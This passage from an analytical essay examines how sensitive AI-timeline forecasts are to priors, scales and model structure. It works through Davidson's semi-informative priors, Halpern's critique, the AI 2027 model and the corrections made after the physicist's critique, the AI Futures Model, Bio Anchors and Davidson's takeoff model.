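| Researcher-year | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

"Forecasts" here means forecasts of how fast research labour and computing power will grow. A late start means counting failures only from about 2000, or from when developers first used roughly as much compute as a human brain. Starting late removes most of the evidence against an optimistic *f*.

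The 28% figure therefore reflects more than the change in trial definition. So does the central 15%, because Davidson gives a late start half the weight in that row. If *f* stays at 1/300 and the count starts in 1956, changing the definition raises the forecast from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to about 10% with compute.

### Averaging the rules

Each combination of the four inputs is an update rule, and Davidson gives an initial weight to each rule he finds plausible. He chooses these weights by intuition and invites readers to enter their own in an online tool.

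| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on late start-times | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar-year rules | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-year rules | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute rules | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |

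The weights then change with the evidence, so a rule that gave a high probability to AGI by 2020 loses weight to rules that gave it a lower one. For example, Davidson gives equal initial weights to the central calendar-year rule and an aggressive compute rule. The compute rule's weight falls to 23% by 2020, and the combined forecast is 8.3% instead of the 13% that fixed weights would give.

Because of this updating, a higher first-trial probability can lower the forecast. If AGI has a 20% initial chance of being impossible, a first-trial probability of 1/10 gives a forecast of 5.9%, while 1/100 gives 6.3%. The failures are so unlikely under the 1/10 value that the probability of AGI being impossible rises to 67%. Davidson treats this as a reason to avoid such high values of *f*.

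### A 10% contamination of the calendar-year prior

Bounds over a class of priors can understate how fragile the 4.2% forecast is. If we shift 10% of the prior's weight to any other distribution over *p*, the forecast after the 64 failures can range only from 3.7% to 5.1%.

The lowest value occurs when the contamination puts all its weight on *p* = 0, meaning that AGI is impossible. In Davidson's version of this test, putting 20% of the initial weight on impossibility lowers his forecast from 4.2% to 3.2%, which is the lower bound for a 20% contamination.

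The highest value occurs when the contamination sets *p* at about 1.7%. A higher *p* would make AGI by 2036 more likely, but it would also make the 64 failures less likely. Even at 1.7%, the chance of 64 straight failures is 33%, compared with 82% under the original prior, so the contamination's weight falls from 10% to about 4%.

The central estimate for researcher-years is 8%, well outside the range of 3.7% to 5.1%, so a reader who saw only that range would wrongly think the forecast was robust. The range excludes 8% because every prior in the class is about calendar years. The calculation for each one uses 64 failures, 16 future trials and the same formula for the probability of those failures. The researcher-year rule keeps the original prior but changes the counts to 160 and 40, which changes the likelihood of the evidence and the number of future opportunities. A compute rule with a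 late start changes the prior as well as these. Contamination of the calendar-year prior would have to reach 37% to allow a forecast of 8%, and 93% to allow 28%.

The bounds also depend on which distribution is contaminated. If we apply the 10% contamination to the prior over AGI's arrival date instead of *p*, the contaminating prior can put all its probability on AGI arriving between 2021 and 2036. The upper bound then rises to 15.6%, enough to include the central estimates for all three trial definitions. But nobody in 1956 had a reason to single out those 16 years, so the width of these bounds comes from a prior that no one would defend. Davidson's approach of rerunning the model with other trial definitions is more informative than either set of bounds, because a reader can argue about each definition on its merits.

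### The robustness claim in Appendix 12

Treating AI research as a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success is unrealistic. In Appendix 12, Davidson argues that this simplification matters little, because his results come from the inputs, not the family of distributions. He expects that another reasonable framework with the same inputs would give a chance of AGI by 2036 within a factor of two of his.

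The tests he reports support this. If failures never lowered the estimated chance of success, the 4.2% would rise to 5.2%. Another variant requires several independent achievements before AGI is possible, which makes success in the first few years very unlikely. It gives 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with 100.

All these comparisons hold something important fixed. The test with several achievements fixes the chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research at about 25%. This resembles keeping the median of *r* at 1.2 in the takeoff model, which also removed most of the disagreement between scales. So the factor of two applies to people who already agree on roughly how hard AGI is. Davidson says his choice of *f* is the most important input and a very uncertain one. He also calls the argument less than watertight and lists distributions he did not try, including the log-normal and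 the gamma.

His framework cannot easily represent the belief that AGI will almost certainly arrive by some end point. For that case he uses a log-uniform distribution over the computing power required, from 10^21 to 10^41 operations, with a 20% chance that AGI needs more. This gives a 15% or 29% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on spending, which is about double the 7% or 13% from the compute rule with *f* at 1/300. A later start explains some of the difference. A uniform distribution over the number of operations would put 90% of its probability above 10^40 and make AGI by 2036 almost impossible.

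A commenter under the forum version of Epoch AI's explainer made a more basic objection, that there is no clear "first trial" and so no sensible way to give it a probability. Appendix 12 explains that a modeller can avoid this problem by ignoring trials and treating the result as a distribution over the total time needed. An *f* of 1/300 then means a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of the start and a median of 299 years, and a sceptic can dispute those figures without deciding what a trial is.

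### Halpern's case against a single probability

Joseph Halpern of Cornell University, one of the report's academic reviewers, thought its central estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single number, but he objected to using a single number at all. A coin we know to be fair and a coin we know nothing about both get a 50% chance of heads, although we know much more about the first.

Halpern liked the idea of putting weights on several priors, but he thought that averaging them threw away information about how confident the forecaster was. He also suspected that the model left out important factors, such as the possibility that a government might turn against AI research or that one country might attack another to stop it from developing AGI. In his view, the probability of AGI is interesting mainly as a guide to decisions, so he wanted a decision rule that takes a lack of confidence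 into account.

The rule he recommended comes from Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), which illustrates a problem with single probabilities using a delivery robot that falls down some stairs and doesn't know whether one of its cupcakes broke or ten did. It can carry on, go back for new ones, or stop to check. With the payoffs in the example, checking has the highest expected utility if the two possibilities are equally likely, but the robot should go back if the probability of ten broken cupcakes is 51% and carry on if it is 49%. A robot with no idea which possibility is true has no basis for choosing among these probabilities.

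Halpern and Leung instead give the decision-maker a set of probability distributions, each with a weight between 0 and 1. The highest weight is always 1, and the weights need not add up to 1. When evidence arrives, the decision-maker multiplies each weight by the probability its distribution gave the evidence, then rescales the weights so the highest is 1 again.

We can apply this to Davidson's calendar-year rules, starting first-trial probabilities of 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 with a weight of 1 each. After 64 failures, their weights are 1, 0.88 and 0.65, and they give forecasts of 1.5%, 4.2% and 8.9%. The overall forecast is the set of all three with their weights, which a weighted average would reduce to 4.3%.

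The decision-maker chooses an action by minimax weighted expected regret. An action's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best available action would have. For each distribution, the decision-maker multiplies the action's expected regret by the distribution's weight. The action's score is the largest of these products, and the decision-maker picks the action with the lowest score.

If the set contains only one distribution, this rule makes the same choices as maximizing expected utility. Halpern and Leung show that it also approaches expected utility as evidence accumulates, if the observations come from a stable process. The weights then concentrate on the distributions closest to the truth.

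### Davidson's reply

Davidson agreed that combining the distributions suits people who maximize expected utility and may not suit others. He had wanted to start with the simplest analysis. Comparing decision rules would have required a much more ambitious report, covering the possible actions and how valuable each would be if AGI arrived at various times. But he did work through a small example, with these payoffs:

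| When AGI arrives | Payoff from investing in AI safety | Payoff from not investing |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | 3 | 1 |
| Much later | 0 | 1 |

The example has five equally weighted distributions. Four assign 100% probability to AGI being far away, and one assigns 100% to it being near. The average probability that AGI is near is 20%, so the expected utility is 0.6 for investing and 1 for not investing. Someone who maximizes expected utility doesn't invest.

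Minimax weighted expected regret instead favours investing, because investing has the smaller worst-case regret. Investing has a regret of 1 under the four sceptical distributions, while not investing has a regret of 2 under the fifth.

This advice would be the same with 99 sceptical distributions instead of four. That seems right if the 99 are slight variations on one argument, because splitting an argument into more versions shouldn't make it more persuasive. It seems wrong if they represent 99 independent reasons to think AGI is far away.

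The example also relies on a distribution in which AGI is certain to be near, and none of Davidson's own forecasts comes close to that. If we give equal weight to his low, central and high estimates of 1%, 8% and 18%, and count AGI by 2036 as near, not investing is better under both rules. The rules give different answers only if the stakes are higher. Suppose investing has a utility of 10 instead of 3 when AGI is near. With a probability of 8%, its expected utility is 0.8, which is still below the 1 for not investing. But not investing has an expected regret of 1.62 under the high estimate, compared with at most 0.99 for investing, so investing is better under the regret rule. This holds even if the low and high estimates each have only 60% of the central estimate's weight.

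The regret rule also has a serious drawback, because its choice between two options can depend on what other options are available. Suppose we add a reckless third option to Davidson's original payoffs, worth 3 if AGI is far away and −15 if it is near. Neither rule would choose it. But it raises the worst-case regret of investing from 1 to 3 and leaves that of not investing at 2, so the regret rule now favours not investing. Many people would find it strange to change their choice between two options because of a third they have rejected.

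### What the average leaves out

One can agree with Halpern that forecasters should publish the set without accepting his decision rule. Someone who maximizes expected utility and has to decide today needs only the 8%. But someone who can wait for more evidence also needs to know how the forecast would respond to it. Davidson calculated that his central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if nobody had developed AGI by 2025. The central calendar-year rule would fall only from 4.2% to 2.9%. A reader can't work out either change from the 8% alone, because the size of the change depends on which rules are in the average and how unlikely the new evidence is under each.

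The average also hides the reasons for disagreement. An 8% forecast could come from rules that all give about 8%, or from a mixture of calendar-year rules near 4% and compute rules near 15%. In the second case, the most useful question is whether computing power drives progress in AI, but readers can't know that unless they see the separate forecasts.

Davidson did publish them, so a reader who studies the tables misses very little. But information is lost when other people repeat only the headline. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a 2025 forum dispute, one participant remembered the report as giving "significantly longer" timelines than another Open Philanthropy forecast with a median of about 30 years. That is a fair summary of the central estimate, but it leaves out the 28% in the corner of the table.

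## AI 2027, its critics and the AI Futures Model

Davidson could show how his forecast changed with each choice he had thought to vary. Modellers can't do this for choices or coding errors they haven't noticed, and finding those usually takes an outsider with access to the code.

In April 2025, AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A timeline model supported the scenario's dates, and in June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique of that model. The model extrapolates a trend that METR measured, so its forecasts depend partly on how firm that trend is.

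### METR's extrapolated date

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested AI systems released since 2019 on 170 tasks. They found that the time horizon, measured at a 50% success rate, had doubled about every 207 days. If this trend continues, AI will reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around mid-2029.

The paper includes a chart of how this date varies. For each row, Kwa and colleagues perturbed the data 10,000 times and repeated the extrapolation. For some rows, they resampled the tasks, the runs or the AI systems. For others, they added noise to the human completion times or tried ten combinations of settings for the statistical fit. The overall 80% interval is about two years wide, although the paper gives its end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. Using only the trend from 2024 and 2025 moves the date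 to around 2027, but that trend is based on seven systems.

The chart mostly covers uncertainty from noise and minor settings. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results apply to real work, neither of which the chart includes.

The paper's figures show how much the forecast date depends on the definition of the milestone. Horizons are four to six times shorter if the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, which would delay the one-month date by 1.1 to 1.4 years. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues, so measuring the month in maintainers' time would add 1.3 to 2.4 years. Each of these delays is comparable to the width of the published interval.

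Other researchers have questioned the shape of the curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) refits METR's original data with an S-shaped curve and concludes that a plateau is plausible. The fit uses a "weakly informative" prior for every parameter, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. How weak this prior is depends on the units, since 10 years is a much wider spread than 10 days. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that, in a later set of 228 tasks, the logarithm of the time humans take predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

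### The AI 2027 timeline model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predict when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". This AI can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast.

Their simpler method extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The ranges below are the middle 80% of log-normal distributions.

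| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Current horizon at 80% reliability | 15 minutes, fixed | 15 minutes, fixed |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 to 4,000 hours) |
| Current doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings take equal time | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
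| Chance that each takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

The model then adds time for making the AI cheap and fast, subtracts the lead that companies' internal systems have over public ones, and accounts for AI speeding up its own development. The median date is 2027 for both forecasters, even though one requires a horizon about 80 times as long as the other.

Their more complicated method starts from the date when AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds estimates for the remaining gaps. It gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. When they also allowed for factors outside both models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

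### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

The physicist focused on the faster-than-exponential option. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *α* less time than the one before, then *n* doublings take

*T* · (1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*) / *α*

This never exceeds *T*/*α*, however large *n* is. With *T* at 4.5 months and *α* at 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028, regardless of its starting value.

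The table applies the formula to different starting points and requirements. These calculations are new and leave out the model's other adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Months if doublings take equal time | Months if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 minutes | 600 years | 100 | 41 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | 45 |

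The last row reproduces a test that another critic ran on the full simulation. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the forecast from the faster-than-exponential curve by only eight months. In the full simulation, the most likely date stayed in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many runs did not use this curve. The complaint that the forecast hardly depends on its starting point is therefore true of the curve but overstated for the full model.

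The third row shows the effect of a different prior. Between one month and 1,200 years, a log-uniform prior has a median of 10 years, the same as Lifland's, while a uniform prior has a median of about 600 years. Switching to the uniform prior would delay the date by 27 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only four months if each doubling takes less time than the last. The faster-than-exponential option makes the forecast much less sensitive to the scale of the required horizon.

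It does so by making the result sensitive to *α*. Reaching 10 years takes 51 months if *α* is 5% and 28 months if it is 15%. The original model fixed *α* at 10% in every faster-than-exponential run. Lifland's update in May 2025 gave it a distribution, and Lifland and Jurkovic report that this moved the median by only a month. *α* can still matter, because spreading it out on both sides of its old value makes some runs faster and others slower, which can widen the range without moving the median.

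Choosing between the two curves means choosing the scale on which to extend a straight line, and Lifland gives each scale a weight of 45%. Exponential growth is a straight line when we plot the logarithm of the horizon. The faster-than-exponential curve is a straight line if we instead plot the horizon raised to the power of −0.15, and that line reaches zero after 45 months.

### A bug in the choice of scale

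In the model, AI systems speed up AI progress even before they become superhuman coders. With Lifland's median values, the speed-up grows from a factor of 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The write-up described this growth as exponential. When the physicist checked it by running the model backwards, the result implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

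The cause was a bug, which Lifland and Jurkovic describe in a correction from December 2025. They meant to interpolate the logarithm of the gain (the speed-up minus one), so that going from a 10% gain to a 20% gain would be as hard as going from 100% to 200%, but the code interpolated the logarithm of the speed-up itself. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the intended method gives a speed-up of 1.87 and the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug made the median forecast about nine months later.

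This is the same as the difference between "uplift" and "uplift minus one" in the log-uniform priors for coding uplift. Running the model backwards revealed the error, because people have some idea how much AI helped in 2022. A tornado chart would not have revealed it, because changing 1.1 or 8.5 changes the ends of the path but keeps the wrong rule for getting from one to the other.

### Where the text and the code differed

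For the RE-Bench method, the write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and predicts that AI will reach the target score of 1.5 in 2026. The physicist found that the simulation never uses this curve. The simulation draws the date from intervals the forecasters chose themselves, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

The physicist first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because the write-up does list the intervals in a table. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed their judgement, but agreed that the text was unclear and revised it.

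The write-up also stated that changing the curve's upper limit made little difference. Lifland and Jurkovic had drawn the limit from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and reported that changing the limit by 0.25 moves the date by about half a year. But the physicist pointed out that with a limit of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The assumed distribution gives a limit below 1.5 only a 2% chance, so the test was very unlikely to show a large effect. The forecasters have since added the words "within this range".

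A third mismatch was in a graph that the forecasters shared widely. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%, and the curve did not come from the model. The forecasters apologised and published a revised graph with actual model runs. They also found a separate bug in the graph's code. They thought the original graph had made new data look like weaker evidence for their forecast, because its curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's central path.

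### Other curves through the same points

The physicist also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. They fit almost equally well, but one predicts an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

Another comparison used six curves, each with a possible rationale. The physicist endorsed none of them and did not consider them equally likely.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
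|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 model's faster-than-exponential curve | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's rate since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off | Never | Never |

Some of these curves fit the early data badly, and the explanations given for them include reasons to ignore those points. The comparison is still useful because it varies something that the input distributions in the AI 2027 model hold fixed. The physicist thought METR was right to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential to only 11 data points.

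The forecasters liked this part of the critique and agreed that many lines fit the data. The physicist thought people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model. The forecasters answered that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that using intuition and a model is better than using intuition alone.

### What the forecasters changed and what they defended

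AI Futures Project paid the physicist and another critic $500 each. The changes, together with a few of the forecasters' own improvements, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland and Jurkovic break down the May 2025 part of this revision. The largest change, better modeling of diminishing returns to research, delayed the median in the simpler method by 13 months. Letting faster-than-exponential growth begin later in the simulation added five months, and uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from software added three. A breakdown like this is informative because it covers changes to the model's structure, which tables of input ranges don't show.

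The forecasters also dropped one argument for faster-than-exponential growth that relied on companies releasing models sooner after training. The physicist had shown that shorter delays would make the underlying trend look slower, not faster.

They kept the curve itself, however, and decided that 45% had been too low. Their main argument was that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. If such an AI is possible with finite computing power and software progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that very long tasks all need similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year task needs little extra to do a 2,000-year one.

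The physicist found this hard to believe. On the model's median settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years in about five weeks, too short for much new data, hardware or training. The argument from infinite horizons also does little to show when the acceleration begins. One forecaster's estimates of the difficulty of successive doublings, made without looking at what they implied, suggested that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

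The forecasters' better answer to the 15-nanosecond test was that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, the shorter starting horizon adds eight months to the forecast. If the doubling time starts longer and falls to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes, the shorter starting horizon adds about 160 years. Changing one input while holding the others fixed can therefore produce a combination that nobody who understood the model would believe.

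### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025. It still relies on METR's trend, but relates the horizon to "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better software) rather than calendar time. A slowdown in investment therefore delays the Automated Coder, and AI help with research brings it forward. Once the Automated Coder arrives, the forecast depends mainly on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments.

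With one forecaster's median values, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old one gave January 2027 with faster-than-exponential growth. The forecasters explain the five years as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
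| Experiments also need computing power | 1 year |

They say better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. Much of the delay comes from how the new model connects its inputs, so varying only the old model's inputs would not have revealed it.

The forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. One moved the median date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and data shortages. The same forecaster raised the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mostly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware production. The forecasters publish the figures from before and after these adjustments, so readers can see how much of each forecast is judgement.

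The other forecaster wanted to extrapolate coding uplift instead of time horizons, but thought the data weren't good enough yet. The three-input uplift model in the 2026 update moves toward this approach. With it, forecasters don't have to estimate what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, for which one forecaster's median was about 125 years, but the model relies on uplift figures that are also uncertain.

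### Which inputs matter most

AI Futures Project published what one of its modellers called a basic sensitivity analysis, and made the most influential inputs the five main sliders on the model's website. The predicted date of the Automated Coder is most sensitive to whether successive horizon doublings get easier, to the current doubling time and to the horizon required.

The first of these, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how the effective compute needed for each doubling changes from one doubling to the next. One forecaster's median is 0.92, meaning each doubling takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last. A factor of 1 gives exponential growth. The forecaster whose median for the Automated Coder was 2029 found that setting the factor to 1 delays that median by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months brings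 it back to 2030.

These reruns change values but keep the scale and shape of each distribution. The scale could matter a great deal for the growth factor. If the factor is *d*, the horizon becomes infinite after 1/(1 − *d*) times the effort of the current doubling, so a modeller could reasonably use that number as the scale instead. Suppose *d* lies between 0.85 and 0.99. A uniform prior over *d* gives a 50% chance that it is below 0.92. A uniform prior over 1/(1 − *d*) gives only a 6% chance, which would mean much later dates. Anyone with good reasons for a median of 0.92 can reject the second prior, but the forecasters describe themselves as highly uncertain about this input.

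METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The paper's sensitivity chart plots the median year of 99% automation against each input in turn, while drawing the other inputs from their priors, so the result doesn't depend on a single baseline.

The two inputs that matter most to METR are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how slowly automation proceeds. The chart shows the second as 1/*v*, but it doesn't show how far the curves for the other inputs would shift if *v* had a prior flat on a different scale.

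### What sliders disclose

Sliders let readers test assumptions that a published table doesn't cover. A reader who thinks that faster-than-exponential growth is wrong can turn it off and see how the forecast changes. When one visitor to the AI Futures Model's website did this by setting the growth factor to 1, the forecast arrival date for the Automated Coder was 2042. The site also has checkboxes that disable whole parts of the model, so readers can test some of its structure as well as its numbers. Forethought's online tool for the takeoff model also helped readers discover how much the ten-year forecast depends on *r* and on the ceiling.

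But a slider shows only the result of choosing a value, and the reader has to decide how probable that value is. The 2042 date matters much more if exponential growth has a 50% chance than if it has a 2% chance. To see how the headline probability depends on the prior, a visitor would need to change the distribution and rerun the whole simulation.

Sliders are also more useful to people who already understand the model. One early user found the number of parameters overwhelming and felt forced to trust whoever had estimated them. Someone in that position will probably leave most of the settings at their defaults, which then have as much influence as they would in an ordinary report.

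Even an expert can combine incompatible settings. The forecaster who got 2034 by setting the growth factor to 1 wasn't sure that the other inputs should stay the same. If growth is exponential, a given horizon may mean something different, and an Automated Coder might need a shorter horizon than the model requires. Both 2034 and 2042 could then be too late.

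## Biological anchors, Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

The AI Futures Model measures progress in effective compute, as three earlier models did. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used the first of these, biological anchors, to forecast when someone could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model put the same process inside a model of the world economy.

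The results of these models depend on the input values, the shape of any distributions around those values, and the equations that connect the inputs. Trying a higher and a lower value for each input tests only the effect of the values.

### Anchoring the training requirement to biology

Cotra's report, Bio Anchors, estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. It then projects the effective compute of the largest training run and forecasts that transformative AI will become possible in the year that compute reaches the requirement. Epoch AI explains in an illustrated guide to the report that treating compute as the key bottleneck gives forecasters something concrete to measure.

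Nobody can measure the requirement, so Cotra took reference points from biology. One is the computation in a human brain over the first 30 years of life, about 10^24 operations. Others are the computation needed to train a network comparable to the brain on tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. The largest is the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts that figure at 10^45. Because the anchors are so far apart, Cotra spread the probability over orders of magnitude.

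The anchors share 90% of the weight, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of them are far too low. Cotra used the weights to mix distributions, which avoids having to choose a scale for averaging, as with Tadepalli's growth estimates. The choice would have mattered a great deal, because the plain average of 10^24 and 10^45 is 5 × 10^44, while averaging their exponents gives 10^34.5.

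Cotra published conservative and aggressive settings alongside the central ones, and a tool for readers to enter their own. The weights on the anchors mattered less than critics expected. According to the retrospective, dropping every anchor except the one based on the human brain with tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

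### The input that went wrong

The central forecast was in the 2050s, which no longer looks plausible. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for training. Cotra put this rate at about 30% a year, and Epoch AI later estimated it at about 200%.

Cotra had very little evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress. The main evidence was a study of image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, in which the compute needed to match an older system halved every 16 months. An earlier survey of other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than the image classifiers showed, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress differs about tenfold between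 easy and hard tasks, and classifying images as well as a 2012 system was an easy task.

The retrospective's figures allow a rough calculation of how much this mattered. It describes a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude and reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. The table assumes steady growth. Cotra's own model limited spending on the largest training run, so its dates were later than those in the table.

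| Growth figures | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra expected | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years, while an error of an order of magnitude in the training requirement moves the date by less than two years at the growth Cotra expected. *Open Thread 422*, a later post on the same blog, relays a criticism from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph of one estimate behind that requirement, Cotra's judgement that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Cotra based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, most of which would have given much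 the same answer 20 years earlier or later. The criticism of the reasoning is fair, but even an error of one order of magnitude would not explain a forecast that was 20 years too late.

### Had the sensitivity results flagged it?

Cotra acknowledged in the report that algorithmic progress was the component that got the least time, and that many readers would want to change the assumption, which the tool let them do. But the published probabilities did not reflect this doubt, and they gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in early 2026.

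In an earlier review, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn argued that the forecast was overconfident because the model used single values for algorithmic efficiency and for the rate at which computing gets cheaper. The retrospective suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified these inputs as crucial if they had been distributions.

I think that is only partly right, because the result would have depended on the range used for each input. Raising the halving time from 13 to 36 months changes the result of the simple calculation above from 17 to 22 years, a difference of about five years. Varying the training requirement across the range that GATE takes from Cotra's distribution, 10^33 to 10^41 operations, makes a difference of about 14 years. A tornado chart would therefore have put the training requirement at the top and algorithmic progress well below it.

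Epoch AI later measured growth equivalent to a halving time of under eight months, which is outside the range. Changing the scale would not have helped, because a uniform prior over halving times from 13 to 36 months and a uniform prior over halvings per year give medians only about a year apart. Cotra needed a wider range, and the best reason for one was that nearly all the evidence came from a single study of a different kind of task.

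### Davidson's distance and speed

Davidson's 2023 model estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. In its website summary, Open Philanthropy presents this time as a distance divided by a speed.

The distance, called the "effective FLOP gap", is how much more effective compute it takes to train the more capable AI. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, but he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, which could mean a gap of one order of magnitude. But language models need about four orders of magnitude more training compute to solve some benchmarks than others, and tasks across the whole economy probably differ more than benchmarks do.

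Davidson's gap is already measured in orders of magnitude, so a prior that is uniform "on a log scale" could mean two things. If we spread probability evenly over gaps of one to eight orders of magnitude, there is a 43% chance that the gap is below four. If we spread it evenly over the logarithm of the number of orders of magnitude, the chance is 67%. At Davidson's average speed of half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of four takes eight years to cross, so in his simplest model the chance of a takeoff shorter than eight years is also 43% or 67%. His best guess of four is between the medians of the two priors, 4.5 and 2.8.

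### From eight years to three

Davidson reports how the forecast changed as he added to the simplest model:

| Version | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Gap of four orders of magnitude divided by average speed | 8 years |
| More detailed model of human investment, with bottlenecks | 12 years |
| The same, with AI automating part of the research and the economy | 5 years |
| Monte Carlo median, without impossible combinations of inputs | 4 years |
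| Monte Carlo median, with a chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

The second and third rows show, more clearly than most published forecasts do, how sensitive the answer is to the equations. Davidson keeps his best-guess inputs in both rows, but the answer rises by half in the second and falls by more than half in the third.

The drop from five years to four occurs because the requirement for full automation limits the size of the gap. The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's largest training run to that requirement. Ruling out large gaps when the requirement is low reduces the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. A modeller who drew both inputs independently and kept every draw would include takeoffs that would have had to begin in the past.

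The same requirement is one of the most influential inputs. If AI that can do everything is easier to train, the gap tends to be smaller, and companies can cross it quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. With a median requirement of 10^36 operations, Davidson gives about a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. Lowering that median to 10^31 raises the chance to about 40%.

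The forecast also depends on what counts as takeoff. *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's full report, calls the starting and end points fairly arbitrary and also considers measures based on economic growth. The Monte Carlo median for the length of takeoff is 2.9 years when measured by tasks in the general economy, but 4.3 years when measured by tasks in software and hardware research. Takeoff is longer by the research measure because it starts earlier, when AI can do 20% of research tasks but a smaller share of other tasks.

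Davidson then adjusted the results by hand, because the model ignores delays in deploying AI and some kinds of sudden progress:

| Percentile | Monte Carlo result | Davidson's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 20 years |

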